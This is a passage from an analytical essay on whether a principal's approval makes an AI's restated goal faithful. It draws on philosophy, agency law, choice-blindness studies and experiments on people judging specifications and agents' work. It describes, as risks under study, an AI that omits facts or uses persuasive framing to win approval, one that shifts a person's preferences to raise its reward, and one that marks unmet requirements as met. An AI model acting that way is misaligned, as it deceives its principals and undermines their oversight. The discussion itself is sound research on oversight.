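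The sceptic's argument also applies to the restated goal. If nothing fixes what the owner meant by "warm", then nothing fixes what anyone means by "mean air temperature" either, so approving the new wording does not make the system's task any clearer.

Even without any general scepticism about meaning, the principal can choose between faithful translations where the original goal left a case open, as with carbon-14 diamonds. This is as close as approval comes to making a translation the right one. But the principal is choosing among translations that already fit the goal, and approving a bad translation does not make it fit.

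### Staying on the same topic

Another group of philosophers asks how much a concept can change before people who use it are talking about something else. Strawson, a critic of Carnap, objected that replacing everyday concepts with scientific ones changes the subject. Sally Haslanger, who has proposed revised concepts of gender and race, argued in 2000 that a revision can stay on the subject if the term keeps its central functions. Matthieu Queloz and others have since studied what concepts are for. Michael Prinzing (2018) and Amie Thomasson (2020) also connect staying on the same topic to a concept's function.

 

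Following Brun, Pinder reads Carnap's similarity requirement in much the same way. On this reading, a philosopher may replace the concept of a proposition with that of a set of possible worlds, even if no ordinary proposition is such a set, as long as the sets do the job propositions did in the theory.

If the purpose of "warm" in the owner's instruction is to keep people comfortable, then "21 °C or above" fails whenever there is a draught, even if the owner approves it. An index that combined all six factors HSE lists might serve that purpose well, although the owner would probably not recognize it as what they had asked for. On this view, whether a translation is acceptable depends on how well it works in the house.

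In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen is sceptical about relying on functions. He thinks people can stay on a topic even when the things a word applies to have changed, and he looks to how people ordinarily report that two speakers have said the same thing. This gives more weight to what speakers accept, but the practice involves many speakers over a long time, and one owner's approval contributes very little to it.

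Staying on topic is also a weaker requirement than being faithful. Zoologists who adopted piscis were arguably still talking about fish, but an agent that followed their usage would stop protecting the bay owner's seals. Similarly, the homeowner's goal and the heating system's may both concern how warm the house is but lead to different decisions about whether to turn the heating on.

### Why an actual yes cannot make a translation faithful

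A principal's actual approval does not make a translation faithful. Principals can be misled into approving an unfaithful translation, which would be impossible if their approval made it faithful. For example, the system could describe 21 °C as "cosy" and leave out what its sensors have detected about the back door. An owner who said yes and later found out about the door would have good reason to say, "That was never what I asked for."

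The owner can also approve conflicting translations of the same instruction. On Monday they approve "hold the mean air temperature at 21 °C or above". On Thursday, having forgotten about this, they approve "make sure nobody in the house feels cold". That evening the air is at 21 °C, but the people near the back door are shivering. The system has met Monday's goal but not Thursday's. Leaving people shivering plainly did not satisfy the original instruction. Because the two translations differ on whether the system succeeded in a case that the original instruction settled, they cannot both be faithful, although the owner approved both.

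If each translation counted as faithful on the day the owner approved it, "faithful" would just mean "approved that day" and would imply nothing about the goal the owner originally gave.

The defender could say instead that the latest approval counts. If it counts because the owner has learned more by Thursday, then the owner's knowledge matters too, and Monday's approval was a mistake. If it counts because owners may change their instructions, then Thursday's approval is a new instruction and does not show what the old one meant.

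Wright's treatment of color suggests a more careful answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that colors need not change if everyone becomes color-blind, because the judgments that count are those of observers as they actually are now. A defender could similarly count only the judgments the owner would have made when giving the instruction. This removes the conflict between Monday and Thursday, but what the owner says on either day is then only evidence of what they would have said at the time of the instruction.

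When the system asks, "Is this what you meant?", a conscientious owner tries to remember what they wanted and imagines living with the new setting. If approval made the translation faithful, any answer they gave would be correct, and they would have no reason to do this.

Most people drawn to the idea that approval makes a translation faithful will therefore want to require approval under good conditions. They might say that a translation is faithful if the principal would approve it when fully informed, attentive and free from pressure. This allows for mistakes, since a hurried principal may approve something they would reject on reflection. But actual approval is then evidence of what the principal would say under good conditions, and it is strong evidence only if the actual conditions are close enough to those. Even if a principal met the conditions perfectly, nobody could treat their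 approval as settling the matter without first establishing that they had.

### Conditions that do not name the right answer

The best reply is that good conditions need not be ideal. Wright's conditions for judging color exclude bad light and inattention, but people meet them every day. If we could find similar conditions for approving a translation, ordinary approvals could determine which translations are faithful, and principals could still make mistakes when the conditions did not hold. We would have to specify the conditions without assuming which translation is right, or they would fail Wright's tests.

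The owner who approved 21 °C may have understood every word of the restatement, paid attention, heard no lies and had no doubt about any of this, yet not thought about draughts. If we required owners to consider draughts as well as meet these conditions, we would also have to require them to consider sunshine, stoves and anything else that might make warmth differ from air temperature.

We could complete the list by requiring that the owner has considered every situation in which the house would be warm on one description and not on the other, but nobody can identify those situations without already knowing what the owner's "warm" applies to. Wright encounters the same problem with moral judgments, using the example of someone judging whether a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. The conditions must require the judge to accept the right moral principles, which assumes some of the moral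 facts that the judgments were supposed to determine. Wright concludes that moral qualities differ from colors in this respect.

We could avoid this by requiring the owner to have considered every possible situation in full detail. This condition does not mention warmth, so it does not assume the answer. But no real owner could meet it, because it requires something like Chalmers and Jackson's machine. The conditions that people actually meet do not prevent the mistake about the draught, and those that would prevent it either assume the answer or cannot be met.

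Wright's treatment of self-deception offers a way to relax the conditions. People can deceive themselves about their intentions, but a condition that rules out all self-deception would come close to "whatever it takes to judge correctly". Wright therefore drops the condition and presumes that people are not deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are, such as a conflict between what they say they intend and what they do. On this view, a person's judgments about their intentions by default determine what those intentions are, but later evidence can overturn those judgments.

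In the heating example, this would mean that the owner's approval stands until something counts against it. This seems a sensible way to treat people, and it gives the system a reason to act on the approval. But the owner's complaint on the first draughty evening would overturn the approval, and nobody can rule out such an evening when the owner approves. The approval therefore supports a presumption that the translation is faithful but does not certify it.

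Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, objects that Wright's defense would also show that judgments determine shape, although Wright's account is supposed to show that they determine color but not shape. This might happen because, if we may presume that people are not deceiving themselves, perhaps we may also presume that an object keeps its shape while someone walks around it. Wright could answer that measurement would still overrule the observer, but that answer would not help a defender of approval, because the owner's verdicts on particular situations can overrule their approval of a restatement in the same way.

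Even if the presumption worked for intentions, it would cover only what an owner intends when asked. Wright's account has to accommodate a chameleon that is red while it sits on a green carpet in the dark, and turns green when someone switches on the light to look at it. His formula applies only when the conditions for judging obtain, so it makes no claim about the chameleon's color in the dark. Asking for approval could change an owner much as the light changes the chameleon. An owner who had never thought in numbers might see "21 °C" and begin to want it. Their yes would then be a correct judgment about what they now want, but a faithful translation has to express what they wanted before the system asked.

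Wright's account is most plausible for simpler judgments that the owner makes on the spot. If the owner sits in the kitchen and says it isn't warm enough, it is hard to see what could show that they are wrong about how the room feels to them. Such judgments may partly determine what "warm" means in the owner's instruction, and a system could learn a lot by collecting them. But each one concerns one room on one occasion, and the system would still have to infer from them whether its restated goal agrees with the original in all other cases.

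## Confirming the old goal versus authorising a new one

When a homeowner says yes to a heating system's translation of their goal, they may mean "I now want this instead". That yes authorises the system to pursue the new goal, even if the translation was poor, but it doesn't confirm that the new goal matches the old one.

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. This law covers cases where an agent does something the principal never asked for and the principal then decides to accept it.

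### Ratification

According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American agency law, an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. The agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes it. These definitions concern legal persons, so they do not directly cover AI systems, but the relationship between an AI and its principal is similar.

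Suppose a collector sends an agent to an auction to buy a clock, and the agent buys a barometer. The collector may refuse the purchase or accept it, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes Chapter 4 of the Restatement, which defines ratification as affirming an earlier act, which then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". A collector who ratifies owes the seller the price, just as if they had ordered a barometer. Ratification changes the legal consequences of the purchase from the day the agent made it, but it does not change the fact that the collector told the agent to buy a clock.

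Ratification is also poor evidence of what the collector said. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, the scholar in charge of drafting the Restatement, compares the right to ratify to an option that the principal can exercise with knowledge gained later. If barometers have since doubled in price, the collector has a good reason to ratify that has nothing to do with the original instruction.

Some principals ratify only to avoid a loss. In an illustration DeMott cites, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to get the money back. Filing the claim does not release the agent from liability, and nobody would infer from it that the principal had wanted to make the loan. A homeowner might similarly approve 21 °C in January because the alternative is a week without heating.

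DeMott adds that ratification can be useful when nobody is sure how far the agent's authority extended, because the principal's assent removes the need to find out. Similarly, when an AI's instruction is ambiguous, the owner can let it proceed without settling whether "warm" covered draughts.

Strictly speaking, ratification applies only to what the system did before it asked. If the system asks before acting, the principal's approval gives it ordinary authority for the future. In both cases, approval can make the system's conduct permissible without making its translation of the goal faithful.

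### What the principal has to know

An uninformed principal cannot ratify. DeMott says that the principal must know all the material facts and that an open-ended approval, one that does not specify what the agent did, has no effect. A California court, quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, gave the reason that ratification is essentially a matter of assent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, likewise requires a conscious decision by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. A Guam statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211*, lets principals rescind a ratification they made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

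Courts are also careful about what a principal has assented to. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court held that keeping it did not clearly ratify the settlement, since the client had signed nothing to that effect. By the same reasoning, an owner who keeps living in a heated house has not obviously approved the system's definition of "warm".

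We can borrow a test of which facts are material from the American Law Institute's related rule on consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duties. It requires agents to disclose facts that they know, or should know, "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment", unless the principal already knows them or does not want to know them.

The most important material facts about a translated goal are the situations in which it and the original call for different actions. The owner of the bay needs to know that piscis excludes seals, and the homeowner needs to know that a house at 21 °C can have a freezing draught. Principals would also want to know how the AI decided cases that the original goal left open, what other translations it considered and how easily they could reverse the change. If the new goal is easier for the AI to meet, that is material too, just as an investor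 would want to know that a broker earns more on the fund he recommends. The position of every sensor is not material, and if a system listed them all, the homeowner might miss the fact about the draught.

To authorise a new goal, a principal must at least know that the goal has changed. A principal who says "Yes, that's what I asked for" about an unfaithful translation has not decided to change anything, and might have refused if the AI had pointed out the difference. A mistaken confirmation is therefore not a sound authorisation either. This limits how far an AI can rely on the principal's right to change the goal. To get informed permission to depart from the old goal, the AI has to describe the departure, which requires a fair understanding of the old goal.

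Sometimes neither the system nor the owner knows the material fact. If the system has no sensor near the back door, it may not detect the draught there and may reasonably believe that the owner wants what they approved. The system does nothing wrong by acting on that approval, but the owner should be free to withdraw the approval because they gave it without knowing about the draught.

### An owner who answers later

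When the owner approves the translation in January, they may want something different from what they wanted when they gave the instruction in October. They have since lived through part of a winter, and they have just heard the AI explain its proposal.

People's answers also shift when nobody tries to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

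Some participants seemed to have simplified their reasoning and begun to consider fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but they found it hard to tell from a record of choices how and why people changed. So if an owner's answer in January conflicts with the October instruction, the conflict alone does not show that the AI talked them into the change.

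### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice that someone else has changed their answer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, showed this with a trick from stage magic. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be banned from monitoring e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

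Some of the statements were on a slip of paper that the researchers had lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing the opposite statements underneath. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", and the participant's rating was still beside it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now reversed.

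Participants noticed 33.8 percent of the reversals immediately when the statements were principles and 48.6 percent when they were current issues. A few more said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Altogether, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of at least one of those views. People with extreme ratings noticed more often but still missed 31.4 percent of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than others.

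An owner who is told "this is what you asked for" might similarly give good reasons for having asked for it. Those reasons would show that the owner can defend the restated goal, but not that it is the original one.

Later experiments have found very different rates of correction. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected only 12 percent of altered political answers in one experiment but 41 percent in another. The paper suggests that the method of alteration may explain the difference, though the experiments differed in other ways too. The first used a magic trick with pen and paper. People don't expect answers on paper to change, so participants had good reason to believe that the answers were theirs. The second used a computer, and people know that computers malfunction. If this is right, acceptance depends partly on how far people trust the record, and a principal who has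 found an AI reliable for years may be especially easy to mislead about what they once told it.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on a task closer to approving an AI's work. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and chose the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer the worker had rejected, labelled as their choice. Workers failed to object in 91 percent of these trials. One chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". The figure may overstate how often workers were fooled, because the language models that coded the responses counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said they had not picked that answer.

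People may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and swapped the chosen photograph in eight of 30 trials. Participants reported 56.4 percent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants picked out many of the others from a sheet of all the pairs, which brought the total to 92.1 percent. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported. Of the ten people who reported nothing during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it.

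This is strong evidence against treating every missing objection as a failure of self-knowledge. It does not show that the people in the park noticed too. They saw only two reversals, in a survey with no obvious reason to contain any, and had several chances afterwards to say they had been suspicious. But people who notice a change and say nothing create much the same problem for an AI that relies on approval. An owner may see that "21 °C" isn't what they asked for, assume there is a good reason for it, and approve it anyway.

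Accepting a false record can also change what people want. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted their voting intentions. An owner who defends 21 °C as their original request may therefore come to prefer it. Their endorsement would then accurately report a new goal, even though it began as a mistake about the old one.

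### When an AI can change the preferences that judge it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Researchers usually model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI takes an action a in state s, the world moves to state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest total reward on average.

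Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The AI can therefore change both the world and how the person will judge the AI's actions. If no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

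In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the second showing makes up for the first, and over three or more steps the best policy is to convert him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him is best even over a single step.

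Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts.

| Objective | What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Changing the person pays if later satisfaction outweighs the cost |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end, applied to everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing |
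| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | The AI may entrench them and resist a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help the person to better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
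| Myopic reward | Present preferences, one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every possible set of preferences rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

They find that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the AI does nothing. Designers can accept the caution, or they can judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. That judgment cannot be derived from the mathematics. If "Bob" were a child who hated piano practice until she learned to play and then loved it, the numbers could be the same, but most people would approve of the influence.

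The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know how the person's preferences work, though in practice they would have to learn this. The definitions of influence also need a baseline in which the AI does nothing. For an agent whose old goal no longer refers to anything in its ontology, doing nothing may mean shutting down, so the cautious objectives could have especially serious drawbacks when a goal needs translating.

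An explanation is one of the actions that can change θ. Suppose the heating system could restate its goal as a mean air temperature or as a comfort index that takes more work to maintain, and could either explain the options plainly or dwell on how pleasant it is to have a single number. After the plain explanation, the owner would rate the air temperature 4 out of 10 and the index 8. After the sales talk, the owner would rate the air temperature 9. A system that maximises the owner's rating after the explanation will choose the air temperature and the sales talk, although by the owner's initial preferences it should have chosen the index. This can happen even if the system doesn't lie and has no interest of its own in the easier goal, and developers who train a system on approval could cause it by accident.

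Later work has clarified the problem more than it has solved it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what people want. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that freezing the old preferences could prevent the experiences through which people's values often change. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. This would give some say to the October owner, but also to future versions of the owner whose values the AI may help to form, so someone would still have to decide which influences to discount.

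### Whether only present wishes matter

One could reply that faithfulness to the old goal doesn't matter. The owner lives in the house now, and it would be absurd for a system to keep following October's instruction after the owner had come to prefer a cooler house and a smaller bill. Agency law largely supports this view. According to the American Law Institute, principals can generally revoke an agent's authority even if they have agreed not to.

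The reply is right when the owner knows that the new goal differs from the old one, understands the differences that matter and has changed their mind for reasons they would stand by. The AI may have supplied those reasons. If it accurately tells the owner that damp air is causing mould, and the owner then asks it to control humidity as well, few people would object to that influence. Whether the new goal faithfully translates "keep the house warm" then matters only as a question about the past.

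Some instructions, however, are meant to hold even if the person later wants something else. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Alice can reasonably claim the right to change her mind, but she asked the assistant to refuse exactly this kind of request, so her present wish does not obviously settle what it should do.

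The reply fails more clearly when the owner does not realise that anything has changed. If the owner approves 21 °C believing that it restates their request, their present wish is for the system to do what they asked in October. To respect that wish, the system has to be faithful to the old goal.

It also fails when the AI chooses its explanation for the effect on the owner's answer. If one accurate explanation would lead the owner to want the air temperature and another would lead them to want the comfort index, "do what the owner now wants" doesn't determine which explanation the AI should give, because it will satisfy the resulting wish either way. The AI has then chosen its own goal by persuading the owner, whose sincere approval results from that choice.

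An explanation may change what the owner remembers asking for in October, but it can't change what they asked for. The system should therefore keep the original instruction and ask the owner what they meant by it before presenting its own proposal. If another equally accurate and complete explanation would have reversed the owner's answer, the system should treat the matter as undecided and show the owner both explanations.

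When an agent translates its goal repeatedly, small shifts in what the owner wants can add up, just as small changes in the goal do. After ten informed approvals, the agent could be pursuing a goal that the owner wants and has properly authorised, but would have rejected at the start.

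## How well people judge restated specifications, and what one approval is worth

A principal's approval is evidence that a translation is faithful only if the principal is more likely to approve a faithful translation than an unfaithful one. If a principal approves everything, their approval is not evidence of faithfulness. The value of an approval therefore depends on how often people approve correct restatements and how often they approve incorrect ones (the false approval rate).

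The closest measurements come from robotics and software engineering, where researchers have asked people whether a formal specification captures what a robot or program is supposed to do. Formal specifications have exact meanings, so researchers can usually establish the right answer and count the mistakes.

### Rules for a robot

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 adults, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems. Each participant judged 30 positions in a game of capture the flag played on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home, in some positions while avoiding red pieces. Each position came with a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when, such as that blue must reach a certain square within ten steps. The specification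 was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win the game for blue. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue lost.

On average, they were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking among the three answers at random would have scored about 33 percent, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid.

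Participants were biased towards yes. They gave that answer more often than no, both when a specification was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. The difference between right and wrong answers was large in both cases (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations, respectively). Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one plan that would win and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all the plans. The homeowner could make the same mistake by picturing one pleasant evening at 21 °C and approving the setting.

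Participants preferred an English translation of the logic to the raw formulas and to a decision tree, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described such specifications as interpretable by humans and found that none had tested this on anyone except the people who wrote them.

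Siu and a different group of co-authors, including Hurley and Paleja, then tried to teach people to do better. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), they gave 55 participants ten specifications each for a similar game. Participants judged each specification valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent. A control group only gave answers. The others had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before they could call it valid, or one losing path before they could call it invalid. For some of these participants, software also checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

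Average accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62 percent, those who drew paths without feedback 66 percent, and those who got feedback 67 percent. These differences were not statistically significant, but drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people spent.

The paths people drew may explain why the extra work helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely than those who gave the right one to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to find real examples of success, but those examples did not reveal the failures. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such awkward cases and show them to people, which is the idea behind interactive approval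 of examples.

The second experiment did not reproduce the bias towards yes, as accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. This may be because participants had to draw three paths to call a specification valid but only one to call it invalid, which would have discouraged a careless yes. But the control group drew no paths, so this can't be the whole explanation. The number of answers also differed between the experiments. There is therefore better evidence that people struggle to judge these specifications than that they tend to err towards approval.

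### Assertions about programs

Programmers face a similar task when they use AI to write code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes that AI systems turn a user's informal request into formal statements that software can check. He acknowledges that the user is the only authority on whether these statements are correct. It therefore matters how well users can judge them.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what the function should do and an assertion about its result. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. The researchers had chosen one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by language models, for each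 of 26 functions.

One function takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. The correct assertion checks that every returned item is in both lists and that the result is sorted without repeats. The incorrect one looks plausible but keeps duplicates from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the incorrect assertion expects [1, 1] and raises an error. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92 percent recognised it as correct, but only 10 percent of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it was wrong.

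Across all the functions, programmers accepted 73.9 percent of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, a false approval rate of 51 percent. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. More experienced programmers did no better. The researchers designed the experiment to study explanations and noticed the difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions only when they began to analyse the results, so it needs confirmation in a study designed to test it.

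Plain-English comments on the assertions did not significantly improve people's judgments over having no comment, even when the comments described the assertions exactly. Programmers who read comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for those who had no comment, though the statistically significant difference was between incomplete and exact comments. The incomplete comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. An AI that explained its restated goal as "keeping the house at 21 °C" would be giving the owner an incomplete comment, because it leaves out that 21 °C is only an average.

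Ten more programmers thought aloud as they worked. They did best when they could compare an assertion with the description one condition at a time. For instance, they readily noticed when an assertion omitted a requirement that all the inputs be whole numbers. When they relied partly on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases. This is discouraging for translations between ontologies, because the parts of the old and new statements may not correspond. For example, the homeowner's "warm" has no separate conditions to compare with "mean air temperature".

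The experiment also counted an assertion as correct if it never rejected a right result, even if it accepted some wrong ones. The correct assertion about shared items, for example, would accept an empty list whatever the two inputs were. That is tolerable in a test that a programmer runs alongside others, but an agent that took the assertion as its whole goal could meet it by always returning an empty list. A faithful translation has to rule out the outcomes that the original goal ruled out, as well as allow those it allowed. Programmers rated this kind of completeness separately, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch.

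### Checking an agent's work

People might find it easier to judge what an AI has done than to read a specification. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Twelve employees of a technology company each reviewed eight of the agent's answers, half of which were wrong. For four answers, they had the agent's log and screenshots. For the other four, they also had the task restated for checking, as a list of requirements each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence.

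Accuracy was 73 percent without the lists and 77 percent with them, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from no effect. The reported averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. The lists helped people find errors faster, but they also raised the average confidence of people who approved a wrong answer from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

The lists may have removed a useful signal. Without them, people were clearly less confident when they approved a wrong answer (3.6) than a right one (5.1). With them, confidence was almost the same for wrong answers (4.8) and right ones (4.7). The researchers had marked the requirements by hand according to the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. An AI that reports on its own translation could easily mark unmet requirements as met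 in the same way.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and approved 94 percent of those the task required but also 40 percent of those that went beyond it. Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They mostly chose "ask", and when the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. The 40 and 67 percent figures are not strictly comparable, because the second group was asked only about actions that their rules had not already settled.

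Yan's experiment shows how readily people approve things they never asked for, but it doesn't provide a false approval rate for translations, because no participant judged a restatement. Someone who approves the lounge pass may have misunderstood the task or may like the idea of a lounge, in which case the approval is a new instruction, not a mistake. In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds or been careless, and they were not spending real money.

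### Judging someone else's goal

Most of these participants were judging a goal that the researchers had given them, which was for the robot to win the game, and each function came with a description. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that they used the conditions for winning as a substitute for the intentions of real users, which would be harder to determine. Because participants could not change the goal, for example by deciding that they wanted blue to lose, anyone who approved an invalid specification had misunderstood what it allowed.

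The experiments therefore measure only comprehension. A principal also has authority over the goal, but that authority does not make a new statement of the goal any easier to understand. A homeowner may be unable to tell that a rule permits draughts, just as a player may be unable to tell that a rule permits defeat.

People may be better at judging restatements of their own goals because they know why they wanted something, or worse because, as the experiments on choice blindness found, they often accept an altered record of their own views. Mistakes are also harder to count when the goal belongs to the judge. In an early part of their research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have the agent compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes with that of daily tickets. The daily price varied, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the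 average price, the highest price or weekend prices. There was no single right answer until each person had chosen one. One of the three also had the agent look for all of a website's tuna appetizers, noticed that it had found five out of six, and thought this was "probably good enough". A simple count of approvals would not distinguish that person's acceptance of an incomplete result from confirmation that the agent had done what was asked.

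A person's own statement may also contain mistakes that a faithful restatement has to preserve. *LeanSide* (2026) describes software that restates students' proofs, step by step, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Experts judged the restatement unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that Lean would not accept a student's faulty step, so the software silently repaired it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. For example, if a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes did not match, the software might add the missing operation that made them fit. Someone who checked only whether the mathematics was good would approve the result. Similarly, if an AI improves a principal's request while restating it, any sensible judge who has forgotten exactly what the principal asked for could approve the restatement.

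### The value of one approval

Bayes' rule shows how much an approval should change our confidence in a translation. Let F mean that the translation is faithful, U that it is unfaithful, and A that the principal approves it. In terms of odds, the rule is:

P(F | A) / P(U | A) = [P(F) / P(U)] × [P(A | F) / P(A | U)]

The expression on the left is the odds that the translation is faithful once the principal has approved it. The first fraction on the right is the odds before approval. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is the approval rate for faithful translations divided by the false approval rate. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the approval does not change the odds.

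Suppose principals judge translations as well as Kaufman and colleagues' programmers judged assertions. They would approve 74 percent of faithful translations and 51 percent of unfaithful ones, so an approval would multiply the odds that a translation is faithful by 0.74 / 0.51, or about 1.45 (the likelihood ratio). If a translation is as likely to be faithful as not, an approval would raise the probability that it is faithful from 50 percent to about 59 percent. Out of 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful translations, the principal would approve 74 and 51, so 74 of the 125 approvals would be of faithful translations.

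If the translation already had a 90 percent chance of being faithful, one approval would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1, or 93 percent. Most of that confidence would come from whatever justified the original 90 percent, such as the AI's record on similar translations.

A rejection is somewhat more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.26 / 0.49, or about 0.53, which lowers a probability of 50 percent to 35 percent. Asking these programmers how sure they were would have added almost nothing, since their confidence was about the same either way. Timing them would not have helped much either, because they spent an average of 103 seconds on correct assertions that they accepted and 97 seconds on incorrect ones.

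Other judges would give different ratios. In *FaithSieve* (2026), an automated judge and two human experts assessed formal restatements of mathematical claims. The automated judge accepted 105 of the 115 restatements that the experts considered faithful and 13 of the 20 that they considered unfaithful. The table shows these results beside the human ones. The figures for Hurley and colleagues' participants assume equal accuracy on valid and invalid specifications.

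| Judges | Approved when right | Approved when wrong | Likelihood ratio | One approval raises 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers (Kaufman and colleagues) | 74% | 51% | 1.45 | 59% |
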